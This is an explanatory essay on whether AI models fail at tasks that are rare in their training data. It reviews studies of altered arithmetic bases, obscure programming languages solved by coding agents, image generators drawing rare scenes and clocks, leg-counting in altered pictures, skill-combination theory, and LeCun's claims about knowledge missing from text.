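Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each, such as the number base in arithmetic. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the answer ends in 3 and 1 is carried. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, where base 10 would give 62.

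The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition.

| Base | Plain question | Told to think step by step | Step by step, with 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it mostly understood the instruction. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so GPT-4's performance seems to have depended more on how common a base is than on how similar it is to base 10.

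Changes to other tasks also lowered accuracy. GPT-4 correctly worked out the results of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the researchers told it that positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. Sums in base 9, for example, have more digits on average. People might also do worse on the altered tasks if they had little time. In most tasks the models still did better than chance under the altered rules, and models that did better on the ordinary version usually did better on the altered one too. The researchers concluded that the models were partly reasoning and partly reciting. Putting sixteen worked examples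 in the prompt cut the gap between bases 9 and 10 from about 60 points to 12, so the examples made up for much of what was missing from training.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a test that researchers at Apple published in October 2024, changed only the names and numbers in school mathematics questions. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions. Most models scored lower on average on these sets than on the original questions, and their scores varied between sets. When the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the questions, scores fell by up to 65%.

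The main statistical objection is that a test of 100 questions is small. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Chance alone would then spread most of its scores between 84% and 96%, so the variation between sets is not evidence of fragile reasoning. The score on the original 100 questions has the same uncertainty, which means that a drop of two or three points for one model could be luck. It is less plausible that luck would lower the scores of many models at once. However, all of them faced the same 100 originals, and if the new numbers happened to be harder to calculate with, every model would suffer. The objection has little force against the large drops from irrelevant remarks. But those test whether a model can ignore a distraction, which is a different matter from whether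 it has memorised a question.

### Obscure programming languages

By 2026, leading models wrote Python so well that short exercises in it no longer separated them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) therefore uses 80 short exercises in five languages that programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands; Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid; Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare programs look like play scripts; and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python and between 11 and about 2,000 for each of these languages. The five languages also have almost no commercial value, so AI companies have little reason to collect training data for them.

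The best models solved all 80 exercises in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with error messages in between. All the exercises solved in those languages came from the easiest quarter. Giving the models three worked examples raised accuracy by less than one point on average.

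These results don't isolate the effect of rare data, because the languages were designed to be awkward. Sharma and Chopra consider this awkwardness a more important cause of difficulty than the rarity of the data. The scores also don't closely follow the number of projects in each language. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, but models did best on Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

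Sharma, Thorat and Chopra got different results in June 2026, when they repeated the test with *agents*, models that can edit files and run programs (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). Each agent could test its code any number of times and submit up to three answers per exercise. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the software that runs the programs, was too slow.

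| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

Both tests used GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, so new training data probably doesn't explain the jump. The improvement came from the harness and how the model used it. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python lets a programmer name each memory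 cell and reuse working pieces, while Brainfuck requires keeping track of everything by position.

When the researchers banned this method, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck exercises out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. A forecaster would have been right to expect these models to be poor at writing Brainfuck, but wrong to conclude that they couldn't produce working Brainfuck programs. The models did a task that is rare in their training data by using a skill that the data covered very well. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues had proposed something similar, running Python code, as a possible way to fix o1's remaining sensitivity to how likely a text is.

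Weaker models didn't find this route. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% over the four languages and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, although the two scored within two points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python software. Access to an interpreter is not enough. The EsoLang-Bench website describes another test in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex had an interpreter and solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck exercises.

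Sharma and colleagues also tried giving weaker models the successful strategy. A written description did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck exercises with or without it. It solved 64 when given a small Python library for generating Brainfuck, which contained no solutions to the exercises. The same library raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, only from 4 to 7. Sonnet seems to have lacked the code to carry out the strategy more than the idea itself, while Haiku could make little use of the code.

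Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the strongest models. All the models they tested have since been replaced by newer ones.

### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

Tests on commercial models leave open how much the mix of words in the training data matters by itself. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained their own models, with up to 3.36 billion parameters, on four collections of web text. They then measured how well the words in each collection matched those in a benchmark. If Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) its share of the training text, their measure is

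−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

A lower value means a closer match. For example, if a benchmark consists of two words that appear equally often, and one accounts for 1 in 16 words of the training text and the other for 1 in about a million (2²⁰), the measure is ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12 bits. If the rare word were 16 times more common in the training text, the measure would fall to 10 bits.

For the largest models, this measure correctly ranked three of the collections by accuracy on all eight benchmarks the researchers compared directly. Almost every benchmark word appeared in every collection, so the differences came from how often words appeared.

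The collections also differ in quality and subject, which could explain the ranking. To check, the researchers took a single collection, kept only the documents that best matched seven benchmarks, and trained models on the same amount of text each time. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the measure. Accuracy on four other benchmarks did not consistently improve. This is good evidence that matching text causes better scores, though documents that share a benchmark's words probably share its subjects too. The size of the effect may be very different in a leading model, since the models tested were small and had no reinforcement learning, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests in which a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability.

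### When a prompt can make up for missing data

Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 a great deal in base 9 and did almost nothing for the obscure languages. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer a theory that suggests why. They treat in-context learning as a process of working out which task from pretraining the user has in mind. After *N* examples, the odds of the right task against a particular wrong one are

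prior odds × odds from the instruction × (odds from one example)^N

In this simplified form, every example is equally informative. Suppose the right task was 1,000 times rarer in pretraining than the wrong one, and an unfamiliar instruction favours the wrong task by another factor of 1,000. If each example favours the right task by a factor of 4, ten examples are enough to outweigh both, because 4¹⁰ is slightly more than a million. A user can therefore overcome a task's rarity and odd wording with a few more examples, as long as the wording stays the same. If each example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, each instruction may also add evidence for the wrong task, and more examples may not help.

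If the task was completely absent from pretraining, the prior odds are zero, and no number of examples changes that. A model may still be able to do the task by following a plan made up of familiar subtasks, but errors accumulate, and a single unreliable step can make the whole plan fail. If a plan has 20 steps that each work 99% of the time, independently of one another, the whole plan works about 82% of the time.

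The theory describes an ideal reasoner, and a real model may behave differently on unfamiliar instructions. Tong and colleagues also assume that someone supplies the plan, but GPT-5.4 and Opus found their own, which was to generate Brainfuck from Python. A forecaster would most like to predict whether a model will find such a plan.

### How a model can learn the wrong rule

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger that a model can fit all its training data with the wrong rule. For example, a learner might have to recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If it trains on every string of up to four digits, the only correct ones it sees are 01 and 0011. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits that data and may be simpler than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

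Yang and colleagues study a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. If the true rule takes *k* bits to write down, then after *n* independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.7%. But this holds only for new cases drawn from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut does as well as the true rule. A more flexible model can express more rules, including more shortcuts. The paper calls this range of rules "coverage", which is different from training-data coverage. The extra flexibility can hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, though it does little harm on familiar ones.

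In one experiment, small models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. One kind had access to all the earlier working, and the other only to the part of the problem it was solving. Both scored 99.6% on the longest problems within the training range. On problems 1.5 to 2 times longer than that range, the first kind fell to 14.2%, while the second still scored 99.6%. More training examples of the usual length would not have revealed the difference. A forecaster therefore needs to know not only how many examples the data contain, but also whether they include cases in which a shortcut fails.

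### Direction, size and duration

The coverage argument was very reliable in predicting that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones. McCoy and colleagues compared seven pairs of common and rare tasks in 2023, and the common version was easier in every pair. o1 showed the same tendency once the tasks were hard enough. The exceptions were in finer rankings, such as those among the three best-known ciphers or among five obscure languages.

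The argument was little help in predicting how large the gap in performance between common and rare tasks would be. GPT-4's scores on two ciphers differed by 49 points when one was 60 times as common as the other, and its scores on two ways of sorting words differed by 48 points when one was 150 times as common. The gap also depended heavily on the test conditions. GPT-5.4 scored about 89 points lower in Befunge-98 than in Python when it could only answer prompts, but it scored the same in both when it worked as an agent.

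The argument was least useful for predicting how long a performance gap would last. McCoy and colleagues did not say when the gap they found would close, and o1 had largely closed it on the easier versions of their tasks within about a year. Sharma and Chopra expected their benchmark to keep separating models for several generations, as models mastered the harder exercises and rarer languages one by one. It still separates weaker models, but within three months the best agent solved nearly everything in four of the five languages, using a model they had already tested.

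## Pictures of scenes that are rarely photographed

Some of the best-known coverage arguments are about image generators, programs that make a picture from a written description. Some scenes are rarely photographed. Few people fill a wine glass to the brim, for example, and advertisers set almost every watch to ten past ten. Critics expected generators to produce the usual scene even when a user asked for a rare one. In most of these cases, each part of the scene is common in the training data and only the combination is rare.

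### How often a thing appears in captioned images

Udandarao and colleagues counted single concepts rather than combinations. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests and searched for each one in the captions of the training images and, using an image-tagging model, in the images themselves. An image counted only if both searches found the concept. Requiring both mattered because in 5% to 36% of the images, depending on the collection, the picture and its caption had no concept in common.

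Their finding that each multiplication of the count brings an equal gain amounts to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching images)

If b is 5 percentage points, a concept with a thousandth as many images as another will score 15 points lower. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in every collection, so adding another batch of web images would mostly leave the same gaps.

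The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. However, among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so scale was narrowing the gap.

Astronauts, foxes and lipstick are all common. Counting them separately doesn't tell a forecaster whether a generator can put the lipstick on the fox.

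### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 usually couldn't draw scenes that are rarely photographed. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that within a year or two a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise similar, would solve such problems. He was extrapolating from language models. GPT-2 had failed a list of simple questions published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and a later version of GPT-3 got most of them right. A reader called Vitor replied that the errors came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that fixing them might require solving AI as a whole.

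They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, with a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

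Alexander would win if the best model on 1 June 2025 could get three of the five prompts exactly right, with ten attempts at each.

| Date | Model | Prompts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to another user |
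| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander first claimed to have won the bet after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen did not generate pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data, asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly on whether the best llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim.

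Other forecasters were also too early. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, and the answer was no. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, judged that neither of the two leading generators had done enough to win, although Alexander had predicted that DALL-E 3 would.

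According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and the bet's appointed judge, the writer Gwern, agreed. Unless GPT-4o counts as having solved AI as a whole, Vitor was wrong that drawing these scenes might require doing so.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but not the conclusion that AI had mastered combinations. The five prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus tried a new prompt with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and GPT-4o failed all four times. Alexander's own harder prompt, which combined most of the old difficulties in a picture of a single fox, also failed.

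Memorising the five prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that was not part of the bet: a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The model seems to have learned a fairly general ability to combine a handful of objects, colours and positions, but it still failed on long lists of requirements and strange anatomy.

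The improvement came with a change in design. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes an image generator built into the language model, whereas the DALL-E models were separate. This fits another of Alexander's guesses from 2022, that a better language model would solve most of the problems. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o or its training data, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the new design, scale and any pictures made specially for training.

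By late 2026, image models no longer had much trouble with simple combinations. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, positions and small numbers, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Willison (2026) shows a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 801 deliberately hard prompts. One category describes scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. An image counted as correct only if it met every hard requirement. In this category, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 7.0% and its GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0%, while the best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 27.8%. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which drew the scenes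 by writing code, scored 38.4%, though its pictures were less attractive. Using a skill that is well covered in training data helped here, as it did when models wrote Brainfuck programs by way of Python.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that failures on combinations would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. So far the prediction has held, but the failures now come from much harder prompts than Alexander's.

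### Wine glasses filled to the brim

Users of DALL-E noticed that it would not fill a wine glass to the top, however firmly they asked. A contributor to *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, attributed this to training coverage, saying that generators depend on their training pictures and that those almost never show a wine glass full to the brim. The contributor suggested asking for a mug instead, since people do fill mugs to the top. The contributor was explaining a known failure and did not predict when it would end, but the explanation implied that it would last until the training pictures changed.

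The failure ended with the March 2025 update that also settled Alexander's bet. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image-generation tool is impressive* reported after the release that ChatGPT could finally draw a full wine glass. Again, nobody outside OpenAI can say why. The new design may have let the model combine "wine glass" with an idea of fullness learned from mugs. But the wine glass had become a popular test, so OpenAI may have added pictures of full ones to the training data. Such pictures are easy to make, and for *full-wine-glass* the developer dogud trained a version of the open generator FLUX on a few poor-quality photographs of full glasses, but did not measure how well it worked.

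The only evidence on wine glasses for late 2026 is anecdotal. *Follow Up*, a user's post about Google's Nano Banana 2, describes asking for a "full glass of wine" and getting an image of a glass with some space at the top. A restaurant would also leave some space, so the image may reflect the usual meaning of the request.

### Clocks that show ten past ten

Analytics India Magazine found that DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 couldn't draw a clock showing a requested time, and attributed the failure to product photographs. Advertisers like to set the hands to ten past ten because they frame the maker's logo and look like a smile. The March 2025 update did not solve this problem. In September 2025, Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *hands at ten and two* described repeatedly asking ChatGPT for a different time and eventually getting a digital watch that read 10:12.

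A year later, in *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures containing three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed ten past ten in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 newest models, in different ways, to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| What the prompt contained | All three clocks correct | All three at ten past ten |
|---|---|---|
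| No time | No target | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| A description of where each hand points | 30% | 18% |
| The description and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Success was concentrated in certain models. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were correct, and 34% of images had all three right. If successes were spread evenly and independently, only about 8% of images would have had all three right (0.43³). Two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 drew every requested time from text alone. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 and two versions of Flux.2 set every clock to ten past ten, whatever time the prompt gave. Nano Banana Pro, the best generator on Hu and colleagues' hard prompts, did badly on clocks even with the drawing.

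MAI Image 2.5 got none of nine images right without a drawing to follow and all nine with one. It could therefore draw clock hands at other angles, but it seems to have lacked the link from a written time to the position of the hands. The habit of drawing ten past ten isn't the only obstacle, because Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew that time when the time was left open, yet got none of nine images right when the time was given in digits.

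The coverage argument led to more accurate predictions here than for the bet or the wine glass. It led people to expect both the failure and the particular mistake models would make, and most current models still make errors three years after DALL-E 3. But GPT Image 2.5 succeeded, which disproved the stronger claim that generators could never draw the correct time. The cause is unknown. The model may have been trained on targeted data, which would be easy to produce because a short script can draw any number of clocks and caption each with the correct time. A larger model or a better design could also be responsible.

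### Animals with an extra leg

Common patterns in training data also affect models that answer questions about pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of 91 animals to add one leg, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. The researchers also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images. The models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% across all the types of altered image, and about three-quarters of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered images.

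Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it detected the extra leg with 95% accuracy. The information was lost later, when the models combined that output with what they had learned about animals. Removing the background from the altered images more than doubled the models' average accuracy, to 38%. Showing the models examples of altered animals with the correct answers did not help, although worked examples had helped GPT-4 with base 9.

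Later models have improved less than one might expect. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of ordinary images but 15.1% of altered ones. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, on which people scored 97.5%. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.

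These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%, because Alzahrani and colleagues used different images and offered four possible answers. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test, so the results may understate what current systems can do. But turning it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but the two commercial models, which are probably larger than the open ones, scored below the best open models.

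Targeted training has a narrow effect. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small models on computer-drawn animals with different numbers of legs. One model's score on Vo and colleagues' animals rose from 0% to as much as 34.6%, but the training brought little consistent improvement on the other altered objects. It supplied the missing examples without teaching the models to check pictures in general.

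### The argument from counting combinations

Against all this stands a simple calculation. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 skills, and a task requires five of them at once. The number of possible sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens has fewer than two tokens for each set of skills, so it can include examples of only a small share of the sets. If a model still does well on sets chosen at random, it must be combining skills that it learned separately or alongside other skills.

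The calculation doesn't show that models do well on random sets, but Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to explain why they might in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a few randomly chosen skills, and say a model understands the text if it can answer questions about it. They assume that the model's prediction error above the unavoidable minimum shows up as wrong answers to those questions.

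Suppose a model fails on a fraction θ of pieces of text. If we join two pieces at random, the pair needs the skills of both, and the chance that the model fails on at least one is at most 2θ. A bigger model that fails on only θ/2 of the pieces therefore fails on at most θ of the pairs, so it handles pairs at least as well as the smaller model handled single pieces. The full proof uses the random links between texts and skills to turn this into a result about skills. According to published scaling laws, making both the model and its data about ten times larger roughly halves the excess error. On this theory, each such step doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at a given level of competence, although the training data can't contain most combinations.

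The same group tested the idea with Skill-Mix (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The test picks a few skills at random from a list of 101, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias, and asks a model to use all of them in a very short text on a random topic. With five skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.9 billion possible tasks. A large training set may contain more passages than that, so the argument that a task is new also depends on the skills being rare. If each skill and each topic appears independently in 1% of passages, a given task appears in one passage in a trillion, and a training set of 100 billion passages has about a 10% chance of containing it.

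GPT-4 combined five skills often enough for the researchers to conclude that it was producing combinations that were not in its training data. Some of them later trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models got better at combining four or five (*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, 2024). Combining skills therefore seems to be partly a skill itself, which a model can learn from some combinations and use on others.

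This is good evidence against the strongest coverage arguments, but it has limits. The theory is about averages, so a model can do well on most combinations and still fail on a particular one. Every skill on the Skill-Mix list is well documented, so the test doesn't measure how models handle skills that are missing from the training data. Language models also did most of the grading, and readers may disagree about whether a sentence shows self-serving bias more often than they would about what time a clock shows.

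The theory also assumes that skills mix at random, which isn't true of photographs of clocks. Lipstick, foxes and astronauts each appear in many different settings, so a model has evidence that they are separate things. The hands of a photographed watch are nearly always in the same place, so a model can learn "watch" and "hands at ten past ten" as a single thing. Similarly, dogs nearly always appear with four legs. This may be why generators learned to draw Alexander's fox before most of them could draw a clock at 6:50, even though the clock is a far more ordinary sight. It suggests that forecasters should check whether the parts of a scene vary separately in the data, as well as how often they appear together.

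## Knowledge said to be missing from text

The parts of an unusual picture, such as a fox and a lipstick, usually appear somewhere in an image generator's training data. Some forecasters claim that other kinds of knowledge are missing entirely because people never write them down, so a language model can't learn them from any amount of text. Their examples include the physics of everyday objects, which seems too obvious to mention, and hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to put into words.

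### An object on a table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, noted on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. "That information is just not present in any text", he said, so even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this".

LeCun claimed that models trained on text would never learn this missing fact, but he didn't think it was beyond machines in general. Later in the conversation, he said that YouTube probably held enough video for a machine to learn what a cat knows about the world, if someone selected the right videos.

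By 2023, GPT-4 could easily say what happens to the object. But the example had been online for a year by then, and public transcripts of the podcast include LeCun's explanation of the answer, so a model trained later might have memorised it. GPT-4 could also take images as input, so it is a poor test of what a model can learn from text alone.

Newly invented examples are better evidence. In a discussion of GPT-3, a reader of Astral Codex Ten made up a story about a warehouse above a lake, with a crate inside the warehouse and a water bottle on top of the crate. GPT-3 correctly answered that the crate was directly below the bottle and that the lake was also below the bottle. The reader doubted that this exchange was anywhere in the training data. This is only one example, chosen by someone who wanted to make a point, and nothing in the story moves. But GPT-3, trained only on text, kept track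 of which object was resting on which.

A stricter test would change a detail so that the memorised answer is wrong. Suppose the object hangs from the ceiling on a string and only just touches the table. When the table moves, the object would stay more or less where it is, as a model that has learned something about support would predict. A model that repeats LeCun's answer would wrongly predict that the object moves with the table.

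Text is full of the rule's consequences, although LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone had written down the rule itself. Text describes people wheeling trolleys through airports and arriving with their suitcases, or a waiter dropping a tray and the glasses breaking. A model that learns the rule can predict such sentences better than one that doesn't. Another comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes the same argument about addition, that a model learns a method for it because Internet text contains too many sums to memorise. Training data that never states a rule can therefore still have good coverage of cases from which a model can learn it.

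### Marcus and Davis's questions

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of prompts about everyday situations that GPT-3 had completed badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, someone at a party stirs lemonade with a cigarette. Given a sentence to complete about why this was a bad idea, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette kept falling on the floor. Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but not how the world works.

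A reader of Astral Codex Ten turned the cigarette example into an explicit coverage argument. The reader argued that GPT could say what happens if you drink acid, because people like to speculate about that, but would fail on a drink stirred with a cigarette, because no one had described one before.

The same discussion includes a better answer from a GPT model, in which the ash made the lemonade even more bitter, so the narrator poured it out. Readers still objected that lemonade is sour rather than bitter and that the cigarette was never described as lit. One reader pointed out that wet cigarette paper falls apart, so the drink would be full of tobacco. The model correctly predicted that the drink would taste bad, but its answer left out a detail that a person picturing the scene might notice.

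Models from GPT-4 onwards answer questions like these easily. The published questions can no longer be used to test whether a model generalises, because they and much discussion of the right answers have been online since 2020. The reader's argument failed for a different reason. The reader had treated a missing combination of facts as a missing fact. Perhaps nobody had written about stirring a drink with a cigarette, but many people had written about ash, tobacco and spoiled drinks.

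### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that works on alternatives to language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. He also says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain, but he objects to language models as the way to get there.

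Part of the objection is about prediction. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of their detail is unpredictable. LeCun wants systems to discard the unpredictable detail and predict what is left, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. He calls his design for this the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

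He also thinks that an intelligent system needs a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A system with such a model could plan for a situation it had never encountered. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't do this, so developers have to train it for every situation it may face. They pay experts to write answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite. When a user asks one of the many rare ones, a system that had seemed very clever may give a nonsensical answer.

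This coverage argument is broader than the one about the table and harder to refute with a single example. The results on base 9 and on animals with an extra leg support it. GPT-5.4's success in obscure programming languages counts against it, though LeCun might not accept that as a fair test. He says systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure language models, and an agent that tests and rewrites its code does something similar. But companies now sell such systems, so a claim about pure language models is of limited use for forecasting what AI products will be able to do.

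LeCun often supports his view by comparing a model's training data with what a child sees. The Decoder reports the figures he gave in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes per second, so a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through it. LeCun says the largest models train on about the same amount of data.

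The amount of text is about right. At six bytes per word, 30 trillion words come to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's figures don't fit together, though. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and

20,000,000 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

so either the total is ten times too low or the rate is ten times too high. If the total is right, the child receives a little over half as much data as the model, and if the rate is right, between six and seven times as much. LeCun's broader point, that a small child takes in an amount of data comparable to a large model's, roughly holds either way.

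It is less clear what follows from this. One video frame is nearly the same as the next, so a byte of video usually adds much less information than a byte of text. LeCun himself thinks that a system should throw most of the visual detail away. The comparison also doesn't show that any particular fact is missing from text. It is better evidence for another claim of his, that children learn much more efficiently. A child understands within months that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden, while robots still can't clear a dinner table. (Robots also suffer from a shortage of recorded movements to learn from.)

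Brown replied that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems not in their training data, and that he saw no sign of progress levelling off. The Olympiad results are a good answer to the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. They are less relevant to physical skill, because a computer can check mathematics far more easily than whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher properly.

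### The virology test

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to explain, such as how to ride a bicycle. Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on it. A newcomer can follow written instructions and still fail, because the instructions leave out what an experienced person sees and feels. If so, a chatbot trained mostly on text should be of limited help to a beginner. This matters for security because many researchers worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

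The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, was designed to measure this practical knowledge. Its questions are about solving problems that come up in virology experiments, and they often include a picture. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, o3 did better than 94% of the experts. Much of the practical knowledge that people had called tacit was evidently available to a model, whether from obscure texts, pictures or reasoning about better-known facts.

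The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In a follow-up with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, months after the survey.

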